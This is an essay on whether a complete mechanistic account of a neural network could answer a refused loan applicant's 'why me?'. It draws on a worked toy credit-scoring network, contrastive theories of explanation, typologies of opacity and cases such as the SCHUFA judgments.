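# Levels of explanation and whether mechanistic transparency can answer "why me?"

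## Automated decisions, neural networks and a worked case

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or largely settles. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift applications, and public authorities to check benefit claims. The person the decision concerns is the decision subject, and decision subjects who are turned down often ask some version of "why me?" Computer scientists have built tools for tracing what happens inside a model as it turns input data into a number. Whether such a trace could answer the question depends partly on the tools and partly on what the person is asking for, so older philosophical work on causes, reasons and levels of explanation is also relevant.

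The firm that runs the model is often not the firm that turns the applicant away. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weighting as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. German judges had found that banks refuse applicants in almost all cases when the score is too low. The court held that where a lender draws on the score that strongly, computing it already counts as a decision under the EU's data protection regulation.

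The CJEU case *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract of only €10 a month, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit automatically. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation in such a case must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

### From inputs to a decision

Many kinds of model can produce a score. Neural networks matter most here because most mechanistic research on models is about them.

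A neural network is a series of simple calculations. Facts about an applicant enter as numbers, called inputs, and pass through one or more layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last unit produces the score. The applicant gets the loan if the score is at or above a cut-off and is refused otherwise.

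A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Programmers run the network on past cases with known outcomes and let a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error, rather than choosing each weight themselves. The resulting network can work very well without anyone having decided what a given weight is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people grow neural networks rather than build them.

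An activation is the value a unit or layer takes while the network processes one input. Activations differ from one applicant to the next, unlike the weights, which are the same for every applicant once training is over.

In ordinary machine learning, a "feature" is a column of the input data, such as income. Interpretability researchers use the word differently, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) point out in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Here, an input is whatever goes into the model, and a feature is a pattern of activation inside the network that represents something describable, such as a missed payment or, in a model that processes images, a curve. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition. The pattern must appear whenever the thing it represents does, and strengthening or suppressing the pattern must also change the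 model's behaviour in the relevant way. A feature doesn't have to sit in a single unit. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units at once.

A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out a step of the computation. One well-known circuit helps language models continue repetitive text. After the sequence ABABA, some components locate an earlier A, others retrieve the letter that followed it, and the model predicts B.

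Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding its features and circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to the researcher Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to separate this work from methods that highlight the pixels on which an image classifier's output depends. Olah has also compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which means recovering something a human can read from the machine code. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain, fairly, that people now use "mechanistic" for almost any look inside a model. The stricter sense, which requires causal claims, is the relevant one for Ana.

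### Ana and Ben

In a fictional case, Ana applies for a bank loan. The bank's network takes three inputs: her income in thousands ($I$), the number of payments she has missed in the past two years ($m$) and the number of years she has lived at her address ($y$). It has two units between the inputs and the score.

$$\text{unit 1} = \max(0,\; I - 30)$$

$$\text{unit 2} = \max(0,\; 10m - 2y)$$

$$\text{score} = \text{unit 1} - \text{unit 2}$$

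The bank grants the loan if the score is 5 or more. Ben applies on the same day as Ana. They have the same income and one missed payment each, but he has lived at his address for five years and she has lived at hers for one.

| | $I$ | $m$ | $y$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 | refused |
| Ben | 36 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | approved |

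Unit 1 is the amount by which income exceeds 30 thousand, or zero for anyone who earns less. Unit 2 goes up by ten for each missed payment and down by two for each year at the address. Because it cannot fall below zero, years at the same address can offset missed payments but don't help an applicant who has missed none. It also follows that the bank refuses a loan to anyone with an income under 35 thousand, whatever else is on the form.

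The vocabulary applies directly to this case. The weights into the units are 1 on income, 10 on missed payments and −2 on years, and the weights into the score are 1 and −1. The −30 is a bias. Ana's activations are 6 and 8. One could call unit 1 a feature for "income to spare" and unit 2 a feature for "missed payments not offset by a settled address", though these labels are a reader's interpretation and the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. The path from $m$ and $y$ through unit 2 to the score is a small circuit.

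Written compactly, with $x$ for the list of three inputs, the network is

$$\text{score} = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&10&-2\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}-30\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2=0.$$

That makes eleven numbers, five of them zero. Ana's network is tiny, but its formula has the same form as the one Barez and colleagues give for a standard building block of the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer stacks many of these blocks and combines them with others that move information between the words of a text.

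The network is also completely transparent. Ana can have all eleven numbers and the cut-off, so she can check her own score by hand and work out the network's output for anyone else. She may still have questions, such as why years at an address should affect a loan decision at all or why Ben got a loan, but not because any of the network's workings are hidden from her.

Unlike Ana's network, the largest real systems have billions of weights, and having those numbers does not guarantee understanding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as the peculiar position of the whole field, in which researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input and can intervene wherever they like, yet still do not understand the network. Ana's network is deliberately small enough to avoid this difficulty, so its size cannot explain anything she still fails to learn from knowing it.

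The inference works in only one direction, though, because a description that would satisfy Ana might be useless to somebody facing a network a billion times larger. A defender of interpretability could also reply that two units are too few to contain anything interesting, and that a large model may have internal features much closer to what a loan officer would call grounds, a possibility the toy case cannot rule out.

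### A score that anyone can add up

Something close to Ana's network exists in Germany. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that in March 2026 SCHUFA replaced its old basic score with one that consumers can calculate themselves. According to SCHUFA, the score ranges from 100 to 999 and is calculated by adding up the points for twelve criteria. The company advertises it as the world's first completely transparent credit score. For the age of a person's oldest credit card, for example, SCHUFA awards between 0 points, if the card is less than six months old, and 81 points, if it is at least fifteen years old.

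*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), shows that people went on asking why. It draws on cases that came to local advice centres between March and May of that year. One man objected that he lost points for switching to cheaper providers. Another person thought it made no sense that living on credit for longer should improve a rating. Someone in Hesse asked, as Ana could have, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

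This evidence is only suggestive, because the federation picked out striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such complaints are. Several of the people also could not work out how their score had been produced, or wrote to SCHUFA and got only general remarks back, so they had not received the promised transparency. But the person who asked about the flat already knew that housing affected the score and wanted to know why it should, so the question does not look like a request for the points table.

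### The complete mechanistic account

A complete mechanistic account is a hypothetical full and correct description of everything in the network that produced an output. For Ana, it contains the eleven numbers, her inputs, her two activations, the score of −2, and a correct statement of what each unit responds to and how the parts connect. It can also include the cut-off of 5 as the last step. It does not include how the weights got their values or anyone's view on whether they are good ones.

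Nobody has anything like this for large models. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention a strict sense of "mechanistic" that requires an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output, and they note that most early work in the field would not meet it. The circuit for repetitive text doesn't meet it either, because it leaves unexplained how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern and how it gets from finding the earlier occurrences of B to predicting another. Barez and colleagues list complete mechanistic understanding as an aim of one ambitious strand of research, and warn that a circuit that researchers have found and tested may be only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

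There may also be more than one complete account of a model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has just one "ur-explanation", a closely related notion by which they mean the idealised explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They point out that the features current methods recover are not the only way to break down a network's activity, so they remain underdetermined as descriptions of mechanism. The idealisation settles this point in favour of mechanistic explanation by assuming that the account exists, that it is correct, and that a patient engineer takes Ana through it.

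If a person had a complete mechanistic account of a decision about her, would she have an answer to "why me?"

Four positions divide most of the ground.

- Mechanism is enough: once Ana knows everything that produced the refusal, nothing remains to explain, although somebody may have to put it into plain words for her.
- A belief-and-goal description is enough: Ana needs to hear what the system in effect took to be true of her and what it was set up to achieve, and can do without the wiring.
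- Only a justification will do: Ana is asking what counts in favour of refusing her, and a description of causes, however complete, does not supply that.
- The bank owes no explanation: it may owe Ana accurate data, equal treatment or an appeal, but not an answer to "why me?"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the reason for a model's prediction lies within its internal mechanisms, which comes close to the view that mechanism is enough. But they are writing about the scientific study of networks and set aside what a doctor or a bank might do with the output, so this claim does not commit them to a view on what would satisfy Ana.

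## What a person asks with "why me?"

Whether Ana has an answer depends on which question she asked the bank, and "why me?" can mean more than one thing. In a stock example from philosophy, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "why Adam and not somebody else?", "why the apple and not another fruit?" or "why did he eat it instead of handing it back to Eve?" "He was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but a bad answer to the second, since a pear would have fed him just as well. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, traces the point to work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974 and builds a general account of why-questions on it.

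### The parts of a why-question

For van Fraassen, a why-question consists of three things:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\; X,\; R\rangle$$

Here the topic $P_k$ is the fact the asker wants explained, that the bank refused Ana. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, such as "the bank refused Ana" and "the bank approved Ana". The relevance relation $R$ determines what sort of thing could count as a reason. An answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$", where $A$ is true and bears the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrasts.

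Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is true, but most people would find it cheeky, because the father wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company". If the two were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would be just what he needed. Likewise, whether a bank answers Ana's question by giving her its eleven numbers depends on what she wanted to know.

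A why-question can also rest on a false presupposition. The asker presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some relevant statement is true. If the bank had refused Ben too, the right reply to "why me rather than Ben?" would be a correction. Other why-questions have true presuppositions but no good answer. Van Fraassen's example is paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, the answer can be that he had syphilis. But if every member of his country club has also had untreated syphilis, nobody can tell her why he has paresis and they do not.

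Van Fraassen argues that why-questions depend on contrasts no matter how much the person asking knows. An omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask why, and one with interests would ask questions that depended on context as much as anybody's. Such a being would have the information to answer any why-question, but he argues that this information is not in itself an explanation.

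Even a complete mechanistic account of Ana's refusal doesn't contain the information to answer every question she might ask about it. It doesn't include Ben's form, so she can't work out from it alone why the bank approved him and not her, though she could in a minute if she also had his form.

Kitcher and Salmon object that if context decides what is relevant, anything could count as an explanation. They argue that van Fraassen can avoid this only by adding constraints that would commit him to an objective virtue of theories beyond fitting the phenomena, which he wants to do without. Ana's case doesn't depend on whether they are right, because van Fraassen himself holds that a factor can explain something only if accepted science already counts it as relevant. Here the eleven numbers determine which facts about Ana could affect the score, and her star sign could not. Her interests can select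 only from the things that made a difference.

### Finding the difference

When India has a famine, a farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for keeping too little food in reserve. Lipton uses this case in *Making a Difference* to argue that both can be right, because they have different comparisons in mind. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why India has a famine when other countries don't.

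Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) defends the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. One attraction of this view is that a cause can explain an event even if the cause itself is unexplained. Ana's missed payment can explain why she was refused, even if nobody knows why she missed it. Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second.

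The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a similar-sounding test, which was to cite a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Lipton objects that this test is too easy to pass whenever both outcomes could have happened together. For example, Ana's missed payment passes because it helped get her refused and could never have got Ben refused. But Ben also missed a payment, so hers can't explain why the bank treated them differently, and Lipton's condition rules it out.

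### Three contrasts for Ana

Suppose the bank also scored Ana a year ago, when she had just moved. She had the same income and no missed payments, and her score of 6 was enough for a loan. She can now ask three questions about the same refusal.

| Question | Compared with | What differs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why refused rather than approved? | an approval for Ana today | nothing specified | income below 43, or one missed payment, or under 4.5 years at her address |
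| Why me rather than Ben? | Ben today ($I=36$, $m=1$, $y=5$, score 6) | years at address | the years at her address |
| Why now rather than last year? | Ana last year ($I=36$, $m=0$, $y=0$, score 6) | missed payments and years at address | the missed payment |

We can answer "why refused rather than approved?" by changing one input at a time and holding the other two fixed. With unit 2 at 8, she needs unit 1 to reach 13, which takes an income of 43. With no missed payments, unit 2 falls to zero and her score is 6. With one missed payment and an income of 36, she needs $6-(10-2y)\ge 5$, so $y$ must be at least 4.5. Any one of these changes would have been enough, as would many combinations of smaller changes, such as an income of 40 together with two and a half years at the address.

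Lipton's discussion gives reason to expect this untidiness. He points out that asking why something happened rather than not happening is partly asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and that such questions tend to be very indeterminate. If the bank had approved Ana, would she have been richer, more punctual or more settled? The network lets us list the possible answers exactly, but that doesn't narrow them to one.

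Adding Ben leaves only the years at the address, because his income and his missed payments match hers. The comparison with last year is slightly harder, because two inputs have changed and they affect her score in opposite directions. The missed payment added 10 to unit 2, and the extra year took 2 off. Without that extra year she would have scored −4 instead of −2, so the year helped her and can't explain the refusal. Lipton lists cases that involve several differences as one of the problems a fuller account would have to solve. This one is easy because the arithmetic shows whether each difference raised or lowered her score.

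Other cases are harder. Suppose the bank also approved Emma, who earns 45, has missed no payments and has lived at her address for six years. She differs from Ana on all three inputs, and any one of those differences would have been enough to get Ana a loan. Emma would still have got hers if she had matched Ana on any two inputs. "Why Ana rather than Emma?" therefore has no single answer, even though both of them can see the whole network.

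Whoever chooses the comparison also has some control over the answer. If the bank would rather talk about missed payments than addresses, it can compare Ana with an applicant who is like her except for a clean payment record. If it would rather talk about income, it can choose someone who earns 45 and is otherwise like her. Both explanations would be true. The same eleven numbers support all these explanations, and nothing in the network identifies Ben as the person Ana had in mind.

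Lipton suggests that a question comparing two people is often an indirect way of asking about just one of them. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill may want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well, with Jones as a convenient stand-in for a healthy Smith. Ana may be using Ben in the same way. But she may also think that the bank owes two similar applicants the same treatment, in which case a reply that leaves Ben out ("you would have been approved with an income of 43") doesn't address her complaint.

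### How people explain things to one another

Psychologists have found the same pattern in everyday explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 social science publications and reports four main findings. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two selected causes and hardly ever a complete list. Causes satisfy them better than probabilities do, and a statistical generalisation tends to leave them unsatisfied unless they are also told what causes it. Finally, explaining is a social exchange, and people fit what they say to what they think the listener believes. The finding about statistics suggests that the person in Hesse who asked what a flat has to do with finances would have got little from hearing that people in certain homes default more often.

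Miller concludes that showing someone a causal chain is not enough to explain anything to them. One reason he gives is that most lay users couldn't interpret the chain, which isn't a problem for Ana, who can do the sums. His other reason does apply to her, because the chain from her form to the score of −2 doesn't single out the step where her case began to differ from Ben's.

Miller also describes a scheme by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber that fits the table well. They separate contrasts between two properties of one thing (refused, approved), between two things (Ana, Ben) and between two times (this year, last year). Unlike many writers on the subject, they also accept plain questions with no contrast, which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact came about. They think answering these questions requires showing an unbroken causal chain. If Ana only wants to know how the bank got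 from her form to a refusal, the complete mechanistic account answers her question. This is the best case for the view that mechanism is enough. But Van Bouwel and Weber think people usually turn to contrasts when something unexpected happens, and a refusal is often unexpected.

### Five requests in the same words

Fixing the contrast does not settle the relevance relation. A person who says "why me?" may want to know what caused the decision, whether anything justifies it, what she should change, or whether the bank made a mistake or treated her unfairly. She may also simply be objecting that it happened to her.

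A person who asks for a cause can be given one that is useless to them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) imagines a bank that tells an applicant the algorithm produced a "no". According to the paper, this may be a reason why she was refused, but it explains the refusal about as well as "because I said so" explains to a child why there will be no more sweets. The paper proposes that a reason counts as an explanation in practice only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. If Ana wanted to know why Ben did better, the short time at her address would meet all three conditions, though it would give her less to act on if she didn't intend to stay there.

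Wanting to know what to change is similar to wanting to know the cause, but the answers can differ. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that people value causal explanations because they can use them to predict and influence events. An applicant who learns that weak references cost her a job can get better ones, and one who never finds out can't plan her life around the way employers decide. Vaassen argues that even if a perfectly good algorithm, reliable and unbiased, handled all applications for government jobs, leaving applicants uninformed about it would still undermine their autonomy. He also notes that a review of more than 100 texts on explainable AI by Langer and colleagues listed 28 things that people might want from it but did not include this one.

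Ana's three difference-makers are not equally useful to her as advice. She would need a raise of seven thousand, or another three and a half years at her address. She can't undo the missed payment, but the bank counts only payments missed in the past two years, so this one will eventually drop out and her score will rise to 6 if nothing else changes. The best advice may be to wait and not miss another. This advice comes from how the bank defines one of its inputs, not from any of the weights.

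*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives "Am I being treated fairly?" as a typical question for the person affected, along with what she could do differently next time. It contrasts these with the questions of a system's builders, who want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. Ana needs to look outside the network to check for a mistake. If a lender had reported a payment as missed when she had made it, the network would compute −2 in exactly the same way. She can see that the input was 1, but she would need her bank statements to show that it should have been 0. To check for bias, she would need figures on many other applicants, such as who tends to have moved recently and whether those people really repay less often.

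A request for a justification is different again, because a person can understand how a decision came about and still doubt that it was right. Miller notes that one can justify a decision by showing why it is good, without describing how anyone reached it. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that decision subjects need both kinds of information, and that research on explainable AI has mostly supplied the mechanical kind. One of their examples is a system that the Austrian employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its deployment stopped in 2020. They discuss two questions a jobseeker might ask about it: whether a wrong classification could harm people, and which ethical principles guided the system's development. A jobseeker could not learn those principles from a list of weights.

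### What decision subjects ask for

Kolářová and Schmude suggest that justification may matter more to decision subjects than explanation does. However, their position paper presents no original data and relies partly on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that even when humans make a decision, people rarely care about the exact thought process and want to know whether anyone can defend the result.

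They do cite some evidence from people who had a stake in a system. In a 2019 project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with members of a local community to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The participants could choose how much weight to give to factors such as travel time, income and access to food. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation somewhere else. Kolářová and Schmude think this was because the participants knew which values the decisions were based on. That is plausible, but the participants had also had a say in those values, and Ana had not. The result is therefore weak evidence that telling her the bank's values would satisfy her.

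There is also some evidence that people ask for contrasts. Miller cites user studies by Brian Lim and Anind Dey in which "why not?" was a common question, but the participants were using applications that respond to a user's situation and had not been denied a loan. The German consumer federation's cases are closer to Ana's. Some of those people wanted a justification and others wanted a cause, but the cases are not a representative sample. The evidence shows that people want different things when they ask why, but it is too limited to rank them.

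### Whether "why me?" is only a protest

A sceptic could reply that this analysis takes the words too literally. People say "why me?" when they fall ill or miss a train, without expecting an answer. Perhaps a refused applicant is doing the same, and the kind response is sympathy.

A case from anthropology seems to support the sceptic. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how old granaries in Zande villages in central Africa sometimes collapsed on people sitting beneath them. Everyone there knew that termites eat through the supports and that people sit under granaries for shade. They still asked why these particular people were under this particular granary when it fell, and their answer was witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard himself thought the two chains of events had crossed by coincidence.

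In van Fraassen's terms, the Azande and their visitor disagreed about whether the question arises. A question arises only if the people talking leave open the possibility that some answer to it is true. The Azande believed in witchcraft, so they had something to find out. Someone who thinks the collapse was a coincidence will reject the question, however well they understand the grief behind it. The case shows that people can know the mechanism and still have a question, but it gives no reason to think that the question has a true answer.

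Ana is better placed to get an answer than the people under the granary. Her bank's network always gives the same score for the same inputs, so whenever it approves one applicant and refuses another, at least one input must differ between them. "Why me rather than him?" therefore has a causal answer for every successful applicant she might name, though the answer may be messy, as it is with Emma. If the bank had instead drawn lots between her and Ben for its last loan, she could ask why it used a lottery, but nothing about her would explain why she lost.

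The bank's staff also chose to count years at an address, whereas nobody chose whom the termites would harm. The bank may have a good reason for that choice, or a poor one, or may never have thought about it. Any of these answers would tell her something, and a poor reason would give her grounds to object. So she can be protesting and still have a question. Van Fraassen tells a story in which a guest, annoyed that a tower's shadow is about to chill the terrace, exclaims, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" He means it rhetorically, but his host answers by explaining why he built the tower to that height, and the guest learns from the answer.

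The sceptic is still right about some of what people mean by "why me?" Ana might accept that the rule is sensible and the data correct, but ask why the one payment she missed had to fall in the year she needed a loan. Neither a description of the network nor a justification from the bank would help with that question.

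## Kinds of opacity and which of them interpretability could remove

People who object to automated decisions often call the models opaque. Much of the literature on opacity starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which Greif examines in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything that matters for understanding it. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and a network can be opaque to an applicant but transparent to an engineer. Greif points out that people with different interests may also disagree about which elements are relevant.

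On this definition, whether Ana's refusal is opaque to her depends on what counts as the process. If the process is the network's arithmetic, she knows all of it. But if it is how the bank decides who gets a loan, she doesn't know why years at an address count or why the cut-off is 5. People use "opaque" for many different complaints, and whether interpretability would help depends on which one they mean.

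### Four classifications

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret, the people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the scale and character of machine learning may make the system hard for anyone to follow.

Selbst and Barocas adapt this scheme in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They regard secrecy and lack of expertise as old problems that have little to do with algorithms, and distinguish two further properties that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". It is nonintuitive if people can see which statistical relationships it relies on but can't make sense of why those relationships exist.

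A rule can be easy to read and still make no sense. Selbst and Barocas quote Winnie Taylor's 1980 account of a real American credit-scoring system that also counted time at an address. Applicants who had moved in less than six months earlier got 39 points. Those who had been there about a year got 30, and those who had been there two or three years got 27. Applicants did not get 39 again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Ana could look up her own points in seconds, but she would struggle to say why a lender should prefer someone who moved in last week to someone who has stayed for two years.

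In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lay ignorance and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program that even skilled people may lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data. Creel argues that none of these guarantees another. For instance, cosmologists knew what function two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. In these terms, researchers who know every weight of a large network but do not understand it lack functional transparency.

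In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) defines two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who examine it cannot explain in general why particular inputs lead to particular outputs. It is training-opaque when they cannot explain in general how its training data produced its weights and biases.

To find out where each kind comes from, Søgaard takes a small model that everyone agrees is transparent, such as a short list of nested if-then rules, adds one property that neural networks have, and asks whether the model has become opaque. He argues that the usual nonlinear functions, which many writers blame for opacity, are no harder to understand than a simple tax system. (Unit 1 in Ana's network has this form, with nothing counted on the first 30 thousand of income.) Size does make a model inference-opaque, since nobody could follow a million nested rules.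 Training-opacity comes from training on small batches of examples whose order affects the result. Even a network with two parameters would be training-opaque, because each parameter might depend on thousands of examples and on an order that nobody recorded. So if the bank trained Ana's network in the usual way, an expert could explain every score it gives and still not know why a year at an address is worth 2 and not 3.

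The four schemes overlap but do not match exactly. Søgaard's inference-opacity is close to inscrutability, but he asks whether experts can say why an output follows, while Selbst and Barocas ask only whether a person can work out the output in their head. Søgaard also classes both of his kinds of opacity as forms of functional opacity, which is debatable for training-opacity. Training is a program run once, on particular data in a particular order, so an engineer can know the learning algorithm perfectly and still not know how it arrived at a model's weights. This seems to be at least as much a lack of run transparency as a form of functional opacity.

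Selbst and Barocas also consider the people who chose what the model should predict, which inputs it gets and where the cut-off falls. Not knowing who made these choices or why can be called institutional opacity.

| Kind of opacity | What the person doesn't know | Would a complete mechanistic account remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | that there is a model, or how it works | No, someone has to disclose the account |
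| Lack of expertise | how to read the account | No, someone has to translate it |
| Complexity (inscrutable, inference-opaque or functionally opaque models) | what rules the network follows | For experts at best |
| Structural | how the network's parts carry out those rules | Yes, for experts |
| Run | what happened on this occasion | Partly: it shows the inputs, but not whether they are true or how anyone collected them |
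| Training | how the weights resulted from past cases | No |
| Nonintuitive rule | why the rule should hold | No, the rule becomes visible and stays baffling |
| Institutional | who chose the target, inputs and cut-off, and why | No |

The entry for run opacity is mixed because a complete account of a run would expose some faults but not others. Creel mentions telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the computer's memory. If something similar changed Ben's unit 2 from 0 to 8, he would score −2 and lose his loan. A complete account of his run would expose that fault, since it would contain an 8 where the weights and his inputs give 0. It would not expose bad data. Creel's example is a score that predicts reoffending from a person's past arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. To find that bias, someone would have to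 know how the police came to make the arrests, which neither the algorithm nor the code shows.

### How far complexity goes away

A complete account of a network correctly states what every part does, but with a billion parts it could be as hard to follow as the network itself. Søgaard gives the example of a model that judges whether a film review is favourable by weighing its words. For a short review, one can say that these eight positive words outweighed those four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that mattered becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory, and there may be no shorter list that gives the right answer.

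He concludes that making a large network understandable is like summarising a book, because a shorter version is easier to take in but leaves more out. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. How far a large network's workings can be condensed before the summary becomes false is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks.

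Ana could reply that she doesn't need to understand the whole network, only what it did with her form. This is reasonable, because parts of a very complicated program can be easy to follow. Creel accepts the distinction between the transparency of a single path through a program and the transparency of the whole program, but warns against substituting one for the other. One path is enough to show Ana how her form led to a refusal, but comparing her case with Ben's requires his path as well, and advising her on what to change requires paths that no applicant has followed.

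Even when experts understand a model, someone must still decide what to tell the applicant. American credit law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The official sample form lists 24 possible reasons, including "length of residence", and the Federal Reserve Board advised that giving more than four was unlikely to help. According to the official commentary that Selbst and Barocas cite, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ana could receive a short, accurate and lawful notice saying "length of residence" and still not know why it matters.

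### The asthma rule

Selbst and Barocas discuss an influential case from medicine. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a model for predicting how pneumonia patients would fare. It had learned to treat asthma as a sign that a patient was less likely to die. Past patients with asthma really had done better, though the pattern looks like a mistake to anyone who knows a little about the two conditions. Asthma patients monitored their breathing and so went to hospital earlier, and staff treated them faster and with more attention because they seemed to be at higher risk.

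The rule was fully legible, but its explanation lay in how patients and hospitals behaved, so tracing it through the model in more detail would not have explained it. Suppose a hospital used such a model to decide whom to admit and sent a man with asthma home. It could show him how much his asthma had lowered his score, but he would still want to know why a lung disease counted as a reason to send him away. The answer is that hospitals had treated patients like him promptly. That answer also shows what is wrong with the decision, since sending him home would deprive him of the treatment that had made the prediction accurate.

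Defenders of interpretability can also cite this case, with some justification. The researchers could question the rule only because they could see it. In a model that nobody could read, the rule might have gone unnoticed until it harmed someone. Caruana and colleagues concluded that models should be simple enough for experts to check against what they already know.

That is a good argument for removing complexity wherever possible, but it relies on the experts knowing something relevant. Selbst and Barocas ask what the experts would have made of a model that linked survival to skin cancer. They couldn't have explained the link or simply dismissed it as an error.

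People may also find a story too easily. Researchers found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the background, which makes sense if one pictures wolves in the wild. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about this result they disagreed about which animal was in the snow and had to look it up. They suspect the story would have been just as convincing if the huskies had been in the snow.

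The same caution applies to Ana's network. "People who stay put are more reliable" may be true, but its plausibility is not evidence, and the eleven numbers can't confirm it. Greif describes a distinction in the literature between opacity about how a model operates and opacity about how it relates to the thing it models. Removing the first kind may not be enough to make a model intelligible. Ana lacks information about whether and why settled borrowers repay their loans.

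### Choices outside the network

Ana's network contains the weight on years at an address, but not the purpose of the score. A lender can build a model to predict who will default or how much profit each applicant will bring, and Selbst and Barocas note that the choice reflects what the lender values. Ana's −2 could come from either kind of model, and the arithmetic would be the same.

The institution also chooses what to do with a score. In one of Selbst and Barocas's examples, a lender automatically rejects everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 per cent, while a local credit union has a loan officer review anyone between 40 and 60 per cent. The two could use identical models, but only the credit union would have someone review an applicant at 55 per cent. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poorly served areas who will accept a high interest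 rate. Selbst and Barocas observe that one can condemn this practice without looking at the model.

Institutional opacity is sometimes a form of secrecy, as when a bank does not release the minutes of the meeting that set its cut-off. Publishing the network would not reveal those minutes. In other cases there may be nothing to publish, because nobody recorded the reasons or because the staff copied the cut-off from an older system without discussing it.

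Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document their choices, including the options they rejected. They imagine a discrimination case in which a lawyer asks an engineer why her credit model uses social media data. If the engineer can appeal only to the model, she can say only that the data predict default. With good records, she might be able to show that her team had tested the model with and without those data and found that including them reduced its unequal impact on Black applicants. This would be a reason for using the data even if nobody could say why they predict default. It might not be sufficient, and Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain baffling however good the records are. Whether or not the bank owes Ana access to such records, she could not reconstruct them from the weights of its model.

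### Whether better tools would reduce secrecy

According to the table, a complete mechanistic account does nothing about secrecy. A defender of interpretability could reply that no such account exists and that real tools could reduce secrecy. A company that runs a model nobody understands can honestly tell an applicant that it has no explanation to give. Good tools would take away this excuse, and courts and regulators could then demand more. They might also make disclosure easier, because a company could describe the one circuit that mattered in an applicant's case without handing over the entire model.

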